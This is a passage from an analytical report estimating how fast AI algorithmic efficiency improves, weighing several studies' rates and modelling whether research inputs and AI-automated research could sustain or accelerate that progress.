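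The same problem affects a cost comparison that seems to confirm the 2.5x rate. Nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73 of training. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold over seven years, or almost exactly 2.5x per year. Byrnes roughly attributes 6x of this to cheaper hardware, 2.5x to better use of the hardware, 5x to better learning methods and 8x to better data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP needed, and together they give 40x, or 1.7x per year.

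### What would GPT-3 cost to train later?

An online analysis from around the start of 2024 estimated the combined gains for a larger model, GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 3.14e23 FLOP in 2020. It estimated that four years later, OpenAI could train a similarly capable model with 170 times less compute, a gain of 3.6x per year. The estimate excluded distillation from stronger models.

| Source of the gain | Central estimate |
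|---|---|
| Unpublished innovations at OpenAI | 3.5x |
| Chinchilla balance of size and data | 3.0x |
| Improved transformer design and training recipe | 2.5x |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2.5x |
| Data quality | 2.2x |

(The medians multiply to 144x. The total of 170x comes from repeated random sampling of the full ranges.)

The largest item, OpenAI's unpublished innovations, is also the least certain, because the analysis inferred it mainly from how well OpenAI's models compared with competitors'. Without that item, the total falls to about 49x, or 2.6x per year, close to the rate in question. Also removing the Chinchilla correction, which can't recur, leaves 16x, or 2.0x per year. The estimate therefore gives some support to a past rate near 2.5x per year, but less to the assumption that this rate would continue.

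### Do the gains compound?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about AI scaling, objects to multiplying yearly gains together. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, its total harvest hasn't grown a thousandfold. He thinks many algorithmic gains are similar, because they help the models of their time on the tests then in use but stop mattering within a few years. Multiplying them together in a forecast would therefore greatly overstate progress.

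He offers data filtering as one example, because larger models need more text than strict filters leave. Another is specialized training data that raises small models' benchmark scores without improving frontier models much. Some apparent gains were also not real. In one comparison involving the open model OLMo 2, an apparent doubling of efficiency vanished once the researchers lowered the learning rate at the end of training, as developers normally do. Nesov prefers to compare old and new recipes directly, and cites a test by Gu and Dao in which about six years of improvements to the ordinary transformer together made it roughly 5x more efficient, or 1.3x per year.

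One reply was that the most important improvements have lasted. Developers still use transformers and activation functions descended from GeLU, and they still apply the Chinchilla result. This is a good answer for architecture, but it doesn't show that the many smaller gains that make up a yearly rate also last.

It is better to test whole packages of recipe and data. Patel and Han trained the 2019 recipe on 2019 data and the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, and used the same benchmarks for both. The newer package was about 15 times as efficient, a gain of 1.57x per year. Gains did accumulate over those six years, so the farm analogy goes too far, but the total was less than the 44x expected from multiplying the separate gains of 12x and 3.7x. Nesov's warning therefore applies to forecasts that multiply gains measured on different models and tests, but not to rates measured on whole packages, which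 already account for the overlap.

Nesov also expects the relevant test to keep changing. If reinforcement learning becomes the main source of new abilities, methods that reduce pre-training loss may contribute less to future models. Forethought thinks gains from reinforcement learning probably grow with scale too, because training can reward a model only on tasks where it sometimes succeeds. No one has yet measured how those gains change with compute.

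The package comparison stops at 1e19 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of Grok 4's training compute. It also leaves out private data, post-training and improvements that matter only in larger models. If frontier methods improved 2.5x per year over the same period, those omitted sources must account for the remaining factor of 1.6x per year beyond the 1.57x that Patel and Han measured.

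## Do newer measurements still give 2.5x per year?

Most studies of models released since 2023 find efficiency gains faster than 2.5x per year, though their uncertainty is usually wide enough to include 2.5x. For the most capable models, central estimates are mostly between about 3x and 7x per year. The compute needed to match an existing model falls much faster, perhaps 10x to 60x per year, but that rate doesn't belong in a projection of the largest training runs.

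### Why researchers now use benchmarks

Text-prediction loss was a reasonable measure of progress while nearly all of a model's ability came from pre-training. As developers put more effort into post-training, this measure missed a growing share of the progress.

The alternative is to measure how much training compute a model needs to reach a given score on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Judging by how MMLU scores rose with compute among GPT models without reasoning, the improvement is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2–5x per year.

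But a single benchmark can't measure progress for long. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on very hard mathematics problems, while recent models would get nearly everything right on tests from GPT-2's time, so researchers have to combine many benchmarks.

### Catching up versus moving the frontier

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, shows why catch-up progress and frontier progress need separate estimates. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, a roughly 33-fold gain in catch-up efficiency. The gain at the frontier was zero, because DistilBERT was slightly worse than BERT and couldn't have existed without it.

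A more recent example comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with about 8.6e24 FLOP. About seven and a half months later, it released the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did better on the same tests with 7.8e23 FLOP of training. That 11-fold reduction in training compute is equivalent to 46x per year.

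Part of this saving came from shifting cost from training to use. The newer model reasons at length before answering, and it produced about 60 million tokens on a standard set of tests, while the older one produced 8.5 million. MIRI roughly estimates that running those tests cost $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the methods for training the largest models had improved.

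### Estimating progress at the frontier

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a common scale. (Anson Ho also led the 2024 study of text prediction.) They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

σ is again the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Because the benchmarks overlap in which models they cover, the fit can compare two models that never took the same test. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units per year.

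The next step separates the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The team estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta, each with four models. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 per year. Matching a year's rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9 times as much compute, so the central estimate is about 6x per year.

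The result depends heavily on k:

| How the team estimated k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama family | 0.18 | 5x | 2x–10x |
| Llama 2 family | 0.20 | 4x | 1x–10x |
| Llama 3.1 family | 0.12 | 20x | 7x–50x |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7x | 1.1x–6.5x |
| One regression on compute and date together | not reported | 20x | 7x–40x |

An error in k affects the estimate twice. If k is too low, the formula attributes too much of the past improvement to better methods and then overstates how much compute it would take to match that improvement. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

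Using all models gives a much larger sample, but it probably attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute, which makes k too high and the rate of progress too low. The single regression also separates the two effects poorly, yet it gives a rate seven times higher. I put most weight on the range from 2.7x to 6x, but the data can't rule out a much faster rate.

### How much do developers differ?

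In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted a similar formula that gives each major developer its own level of efficiency. They used 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last of three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 19 months apart, which makes the gain roughly 3.5x per year.

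The gain was uneven, though. The published coefficients imply a 7.8-fold improvement by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and none after that. Among major developers, the total gain was only 2.2-fold, or about 1.6x per year, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero progress.

The differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A single efficiency multiplier for the whole industry is therefore only a rough average.

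Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, which looks too high for progress since GPT-4. They use Llama 2 70B as their early frontier model, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4. Their compute figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4e27 FLOP, or 13 times the hardware-based estimate used above. Together, these choices make compute appear to grow almost 5,000-fold, when the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was probably closer to 14-fold. The team still found compute to be the largest factor after excluding such uncertain figures, but this removed many of the leading closed models from the analysis.

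### How MIRI gets 16x to 60x

MIRI measures catch-up progress directly, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, MIRI finds the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through these models shows how quickly the required compute fell.

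GPT-4, for example, was the first model in the data to score at least 20, in March 2023. Seven more models had each set a new low by July 2025. The fitted line falls by 0.93 orders of magnitude per year, or 8.6x. Repeating this for every fifth point on the index gives:

| Score to reach | First reached in the data | Record-setting models | Orders of magnitude per year | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
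| 5 | March 2023 | 7 | 1.20 | 16x | 5 |
| 10 | March 2023 | 3 | 1.85 | 70x | 5 |
| 15 | March 2023 | 6 | 1.04 | 11x | 8 |
| 20 | March 2023 | 8 | 0.93 | 8.6x | 9 |
| 25 | July 2024 | 7 | 2.32 | 210x | 9 |
| 30 | December 2024 | 5 | 1.22 | 17x | 8 |
| 35 | January 2025 | 5 | 1.41 | 26x | 8 |
| 40 | January 2025 | 6 | 1.22 | 17x | 8 |
| 45 | February 2025 | 6 | 4.48 | 30,000x | 8 |
| 50 | August 2025 | 2 | 0.32 | 2.1x | 0 |
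| 55 | August 2025 | 2 | 1.05 | 11x | 0 |
| 60 | August 2025 | 2 | 0.75 | 5.7x | 0 |

The median slope is 1.21, which gives 16x per year. The weighted mean is 1.76, which gives 57x, rounded to 60x in the title. The weights are subjective, and the top three scores have zero weight because their lines cover less than two months each.

The median is a better summary than the mean, because the line for a score of 45 pulls the mean up sharply. Without that line, the weighted mean would be about 25x. The line starts with Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but the industry's methods didn't improve that much in that time.

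Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same approach on their own capability scale. They got a median of about 10x per year, with results ranging from 2x to 400x, and considered it too unreliable for their main estimate.

### Objections to the catch-up estimate

One critic of the MIRI analysis argued that a method whose results run from 2x to 30,000x can't be reliable. The author replied that he was also unsure of the exact figure, but that most of the range was above the 3x he had previously believed. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted mean only to 44x and left the median at 16x. The author's overall estimate was 20x per year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. The critic agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress. He forecast that the compute needed to reach a score of 65 would fall 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

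The method also selects for errors, because it picks the model with the least training compute at each level. A model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated is therefore likely to set a record. The author corrected several such cases by hand after early versions gave rates as high as 200x.

Another problem is that the data omit some closed models. OpenAI's o1 is left out because it has no compute estimate, but it probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. Including it could make the steepest line much flatter. But the missing models include some of the most efficient, and the critic thought that omitting them would usually make progress look too slow.

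Newer models may also score better because their developers trained for the tests, or because the questions leaked into the training data. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. Models did 0.12 units better on the reported benchmarks, which could be chance. But at the average k, 0.12 units corresponds to a doubling of training compute, so even a modest effect could noticeably inflate a yearly rate.

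Whether some objections matter depends on what the estimate is for. The compute figures for distilled models leave out the compute used to train the teacher. The author considers this appropriate for catch-up progress, because anyone trying to match an existing model can often learn from its outputs. That justifies the omission when estimating how soon a small group could reproduce a dangerous ability, but not when forecasting how capable the best model will be.

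The same applies to reasoning models, which can need less training because they use more compute when answering. The author thinks this matters little for misuse, since running a model for one harmful task is usually cheap. The critic replied that running costs matter for the harder tasks businesses now want models to do.

### What falling prices add

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studies the cost of running models rather than training them. It combines archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to estimate how quickly the price of a given score fell. The estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

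For all such models, the price fell 5x per year on graduate-level science questions and 12x on competition mathematics. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, the team looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. Their prices fell about 4.6x per year on both tests. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware leaves a gain of 3.2x per year on science (90% interval 1.5x to 6.8x) and 3.3x on mathematics (1.4x to 7.9x).

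Replacing the hardware adjustment of 1.43x per year with the 1.49x that Epoch AI reports for recent chips would lower both results only slightly, to about 3.1x. The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the gain fell to 1.9x on mathematics and 0.85x on science, which would mean that efficiency on science got slightly worse.

The estimate of roughly 3x is close to the older figures for training, but it doesn't confirm them, because the price data can't separate the different reasons that running costs fall. The cost of running a model depends mainly on its size. If developers keep model size and training data in balance, size grows only with the square root of training compute, so a 3.2-fold saving in running costs would correspond to a tenfold saving in training compute. But developers can also cut running costs by training a small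 model for longer, which may save no training compute, or by improving the software that serves models to users.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates and gets almost exactly 2.5x per year, with a range of about 1.5x to 7.5x. The main input is Gundlach and colleagues' price result for science questions, and the other three come from earlier work on training, so this isn't an independent confirmation either. The paper also deliberately measures efficiency in use, because one of its topics is how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run.

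### The one-time gain from reasoning models

Epoch AI estimated from science and mathematics benchmarks that early reasoning models gave a roughly tenfold compute saving, equal to two and a half years of progress at 2.5x per year. Developers can keep improving reasoning, but they can switch from ordinary models to reasoning models only once. A rate measured over a period that includes the switch will therefore be too high for later years unless another change of similar size follows.

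The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shows how much reasoning could affect the estimate. GPT-5 was 1.05 units more capable on Ho and colleagues' scale, and they put its training compute at about a fifth of Grok 4's, or 1e26 FLOP. That is nearly five times GPT-4's compute, and at the average k, the increase accounts for 0.26 units. The other 0.79 units are equivalent to a 110-fold gain in efficiency over 2.4 years, or 7x per year. Excluding the tenfold gain from reasoning leaves an 11-fold gain, or 2.7x per year.

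The result is close to 2.5x, but the calculation is rough. Using the other families' values of k instead of the average gives results from 1.8x to 7.6x. The tenfold figure also comes from subjects where reasoning helps a lot, so the gain across all 38 benchmarks may have been smaller, and other methods would then account for more of the improvement. Still, a single change could plausibly account for much of the difference between 2.5x and the higher frontier estimates.

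There is little other evidence on post-training. Epoch AI cites estimates of 5x to 30x for individual techniques, and Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3x per year without explaining it. Developers don't publish enough about their post-training compute for outsiders to fit a trend.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' capability scale with different units, is useful for tracking how fast AI is improving overall. In the original data, the best models improved nearly twice as fast after April 2024, at 0.69 units per year, up from 0.35. The change began several months before the first reasoning models, so those models probably don't explain all of it. Noise can also produce an apparent acceleration, and the method detected one in 38% of simulations where progress was perfectly steady.

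The index alone can't show how much of the improvement came from software, because it doesn't include training compute. A better score could come from a larger training run, a better method or more computation when the model answers. To get an efficiency rate, a researcher has to add compute estimates and choose a value of k, and these two steps introduce most of the uncertainty.

A single index also hides differences between kinds of ability. Anthropic's models do better on programming and worse on images than their index scores predict, while Google's show roughly the opposite pattern. If developers shift effort toward skills that the benchmarks cover, the index will rise faster than general ability.

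### Which rate belongs in a projection?

| What the rate describes | Source and method | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the most capable models | Ho and colleagues, k from model families | 6x | 1x–50x across families |
| Training the most capable models | Ho and colleagues, k from all models | 2.7x | 1.1x–6.5x |
| Training models of all sizes | Mertens and colleagues, methods shared by all developers | 3.5x (arithmetic) | none given |
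| Catching up with existing models | Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | 10x | 2x–400x |
| Catching up with existing models | MIRI, median and weighted mean | 16x and 57x | 2x–200x (overall judgment) |
| Running open-weight models | Gundlach and colleagues, prices after hardware | 3.2x–3.3x | 1.4x–7.9x |
| Mixed, mainly running models | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |
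| All training, including post-training | Epoch AI, one researcher's best guess | 10x | 2x–50x |
| Overall efficiency | Dario Amodei's guess | 4x | none given |

A projection of frontier training compute needs the first kind of rate, because it estimates how much more compute the old methods would need to match the best new model. The last two rows are judgments rather than measurements. Amodei presumably knows more than outsiders about Anthropic's methods, but nobody outside the company can check his figure.

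Anson Ho, who made the 10x guess, gives a reason to doubt it over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so 10x per year would make the newer methods about a million times as efficient, even though the two designs are fairly similar. At 2.5x per year, the gain would be a little over 200-fold. Better data and scale-dependent gains could explain some of the difference, but Ho isn't convinced that they explain all of it.

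Catch-up rates are also hard to reconcile with how quickly the frontier has moved. At the average k, methods that cut the compute needed by 57x per year would raise capability by 0.68 units annually, but the best models gained only 0.55 units per year from methods and compute together. A rate of 16x would account for 0.47 of those 0.55 units, so compute could have grown only about 1.6x per year, well below the observed trend. The faster progress since April 2024 is easier to reconcile with 16x, but that period includes the switch to reasoning models.

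Mistakenly using a catch-up rate would change the answer for 2025. At 16x per year from GPT-4's release, Grok 4 would count as about 3e29 effective FLOP, above the 1e29 target, instead of 4.2e27 at 2.5x. The frontier estimates of 2.7x and 6x would put it at about 5e27 and 3e28, both below the target.

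## What would keep the rate up, and what would slow it?

Developers have sustained fast algorithmic progress while putting far more staff and compute into research every year. If those inputs grow more slowly, the efficiency gain will probably fall. In a standard growth model, cutting input growth from 4x to 2x per year eventually reduces the efficiency gain from 2.5x to about 1.6x per year. AI systems that take over part of the research could offset some or all of that decline, but nobody has measured their effect well.

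### Three sources of progress

In 2023, Matthew Barnett listed three possible sources of algorithmic progress:

- theoretical insights, which developers can adopt quickly
- ideas that become useful only once there is enough computing power
- experimentation, in which researchers spend compute on trying out many variants of a method

Barnett doubted that algorithmic progress comes from insight alone. In chess programs and in software for logic and optimization problems, better algorithms have contributed about as much as faster hardware. That would be an odd coincidence if insight were the only cause, but it makes sense if faster hardware makes new ideas usable or experiments cheaper. One critic replied that a third factor, such as how fast researchers learn and communicate, could determine how quickly both improve. Barnett answered that such a factor should have made other technologies improve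 just as quickly. He held his conclusion only tentatively.

A slowdown in compute growth would affect the three sources of progress differently. If progress comes from insight, it can continue as long as the supply of good researchers keeps growing. If it comes from ideas that need scale, such as replacing LSTMs with transformers, the measured gain falls as soon as the largest training runs stop growing. This may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because compute was growing, and that if it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work better at a fixed scale.

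If progress comes from experiments, it depends on the compute available for research, not on the size of the largest training run. If compute growth slows, developers can't make up the shortfall in research for long by taking compute from their final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final runs. Moving all of that 10% to experiments would increase their compute by 11%, about as much as one month of growth at 4x per year.

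### A simple growth model

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to algorithmic efficiency, it is:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency multiplier, R is the amount of research input and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

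g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

More research input raises this rate, while the progress already made lowers it. The rate stays constant only when the two effects cancel, which happens when λ × g_R = β × g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of research input. Over the long run, therefore:

g_A = r × g_R, with r = λ/β

The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Suppose research input has grown 4x per year and efficiency 2.5x. Then r is the natural log of 2.5 divided by the natural log of 4, or 0.92/1.39 = 0.66. If input growth falls to 2x per year, the log growth rate of efficiency eventually falls to 0.66 × 0.69 = 0.46, or about 1.6x per year.

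The value of r doesn't affect this result. Going from 4x to 2x halves the growth rate of inputs on a log scale, so the growth rate of efficiency also halves, from 2.5x to the square root of 2.5. The speed of the decline depends on λ:

| Years after the change | Inputs grow 2x, λ = 1 (arithmetic) | Inputs grow 2x, λ = 0.5 (arithmetic) | Inputs stop growing, λ = 1 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50x | 2.50x | 2.50x |
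| 1 | 1.84x | 2.03x | 1.47x |
| 2 | 1.69x | 1.84x | 1.27x |
| 3 | 1.63x | 1.74x | 1.19x |
| 5 | 1.59x | 1.65x | 1.12x |
| Eventually | 1.58x | 1.58x | 1.00x |

Each entry is the yearly rate at that moment. Most of the decline comes within two or three years, so a slowdown in inputs could affect even a fairly short projection.

The input growth of 4x in this example is close to the growth of training compute. Researchers who count staff instead get a higher r, because staff numbers have grown more slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by a staff growth rate of 0.86, or about 2.4x per year, and gets 1.07. It also collects earlier estimates from several fields:

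| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI, the paper's own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and inputs both triple each year, which makes the ratio r equal to 1. The ratio matters little for predicting the effect of slower input growth, but it greatly affects whether AI researchers could sustain progress by themselves.

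### What the model assumes

The calculation assumes that efficiency and inputs both grew steadily in the past. The regression studies didn't establish this for efficiency, so r could be wrong even if the average rates are right. The model also keeps λ and β constant, which rules out both a ceiling on efficiency and a new design as important as the transformer.

Combining staff and compute in a single number, R, is another simplification. One way to combine them is to weight each input's growth by its share of spending, as Cunningham and colleagues do. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose compute makes up the other two-thirds and its growth falls from 4x to 2x per year, while staff numbers keep growing 2.5x per year. The efficiency gain then settles at about 1.8x per year instead of 1.6x.

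However, staff can't keep growing at such rates for long. At 2.4x per year, a company's staff would grow 80-fold in five years. Research compute is subject to the same limits on chips, power and money as training compute.

Better algorithms can help fund further research by making AI more useful. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while better algorithms rapidly reduced the compute needed for a given result. More efficient methods make large training runs more worthwhile and let customers buy more and better AI services. But demand could eventually level off, as it did for conventional computers. US spending on computing infrastructure reached about 1% of economic output around 2000, then its share fell. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this if it can replace human labor across much of the economy. If it can't, further efficiency gains might mainly reduce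 spending, and research budgets would probably grow more slowly.

### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

If compute growth slows, developers could hire more people or use AI systems to design better experiments. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, extra research labor can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute increasingly limits progress.

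*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, the companies' compute per employee rose about 2.6%. The estimated elasticity is therefore 2.58, which means labor and compute are good substitutes.

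The answer reversed in a version of the model that allowed for the growing size of the largest models. This version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest model, so the relevant input is research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor can't replace such experiments at all.

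Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first uses better data, but adding training compute to the regression completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correct.

The second version has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the regression. Training compute then cancels out, so the estimated elasticity depends only on how the number of employees changed with prices, which is weak evidence of how much researchers need large experiments.

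Even the one-third figure is uncertain. It comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final runs. If the ratio stayed constant, its level doesn't matter, because the regression absorbs it. But if the ratio changed over time, both elasticities could be wrong.

Under the second version, slower growth in training compute might not slow research much. If growth in research compute slows equally, developers can still run the same number of near-frontier experiments. Progress would slow if growth in research compute slowed more than growth in training compute, and extra staff couldn't make up the difference.

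### How much compute have new methods needed?

More direct evidence comes from the experiments behind successful methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett mentioned above) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used in the experiments reported in the original paper.

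Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP. Some of these were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations, so researchers didn't have to train a full model to check the result. Testing them could still require many chips. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, used negligible compute in total, but its developers tested it on hardware with the combined peak speed of about 50 H100s.

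Among the other innovations, the compute used grew 2.53x per year (95% interval 1.86x to 3.38x). This is close to the 2.5x efficiency rate but measures a different quantity. Compute for the largest training runs grew much faster, at 4x to 5x per year, so the reported experiments shrank relative to the frontier. That counts against the idea that researchers need near-frontier experiments to find useful methods. The transformer, which had the largest effect in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, took only about 4e19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips.

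Peter Barnett also calculated that about half of the innovations would have fit under a limit equal to the FLOP used to train GPT-2, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need 1e24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A company with 100,000 H100s could run 100 such projects at once.

These figures understate how much compute research takes, because published papers rarely report failed experiments or the later work of testing whether a method holds up in large models. The list also excludes private methods at the leading companies and all post-training. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. The growth in compute per innovation may also reflect what researchers had available, since they used more as their hardware grew. The study makes it plausible that good ideas can start with little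 compute, but it can't show how much of the 2.5x gain would remain if research compute stopped growing.

### How much does AI speed up the research?

Companies now report heavy use of AI in their own research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes an index in which Anthropic divides its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weights each by staff time and uses its own models to rate how far AI has automated it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February.

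The speedup from automating 26% of the human work in research depends on how far tasks can replace each other. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, the same staff can do everything about 1.35 times as fast. If tasks can replace each other to the degree the paper assumes, the limit rises to about 2.2 times, but reaching it would take unlimited compute to run the AI systems. These calculations leave out any help Claude may give people with the other 74% of the work.

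Other indicators have also risen. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run AI coding tools internally grew 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which found that contributors merged code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. These figures show that AI now does much more of the coding, but more code doesn't necessarily mean faster algorithmic progress.

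To connect such figures to progress, Cunningham and colleagues calculate when AI improvement would sustain its own acceleration without more staff or compute:

r × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain per unit of efficiency) > 1

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the capability measure used here, multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points. If r equals 1, each extra point must therefore make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

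Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. This is the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from AI, spread evenly over the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained in the same period. The researchers think the engineers' figure is probably too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

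This conclusion depends on r. If r is 1.89, the estimate for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, just below the estimated gain. The threshold rises to 23% if r is 0.66, an illustrative value.

Even feedback too weak to sustain an acceleration can keep the rate near 2.5x. If L is the left side of the condition above, the long-run growth of efficiency becomes r × g_R / (1 − L), where g_R now covers only the growth of staff and compute. An L of 0.5 would exactly offset a halving of g_R. The next table uses r = 1 and applies different estimates of AI's effect on productivity to the same 16-point gain. The two lower estimates are the ends of the range that METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, found in a 2026 survey of technical workers.

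| Productivity gain from AI | Gain per point (arithmetic) | L (arithmetic) | Efficiency gain per year after input growth halves (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 1.6x |
| 1.4x | 2% | 0.14 | 1.7x |
| 2x | 4% | 0.28 | 1.9x |
| 4x | 9% | 0.56 | 2.9x |

The survey's estimates would offset only part of the slowdown, while the engineers' estimate would more than offset it. All three may be too high, because they are self-reported and because making people more productive speeds up only the human part of research. But the table leaves out the further help that research should get as larger training runs make AI systems more capable.

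In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, progress accelerates without more staff or compute only if efficiency at least doubles for each doubling of research input and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, which the paper says should not be read as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

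The model doesn't include compute for experiments, and leaving it out makes acceleration easier. If labor and experiments are poor substitutes, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, a growing number of AI researchers would soon be waiting for experimental results.

There may also be limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In a report published by Epoch AI in July 2026, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers. In the growth model, λ would then fall as the number of researchers rises, so an estimate of r from human research teams could be too high for AI ones.

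AI may also speed up only certain kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training method with two necessary parts, each of which uses compute. If the parts use the same amount at first and AI improves only one of them, the total compute needed can never fall by more than half. Work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, may improve quickly and then reach such a limit. Efficiency would then grow faster only temporarily.

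In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave 8%. These forecasts predate most of the growth in AI coding during 2026.

### Telling a steady rate from a changing one

A slowdown would take time to detect. If input growth halved today and λ were 1, efficiency would improve about sixfold over three years, compared with 15.6-fold at a steady 2.5x. This 2.6-fold difference is little more than the average error in Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates of training compute, so researchers comparing two models could easily miss it. They need the actual training compute of models released since 2024.

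Judging whether the rate can last also requires knowing how fast research inputs are growing. If efficiency kept improving 2.5x per year while staff and compute grew more slowly, that would be good evidence that the rate can last and that AI or better research practices are making up the difference. It would be a bad sign if developers had to increase their inputs faster than before to achieve the same 2.5x. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, since there are no public figures for the last of these.

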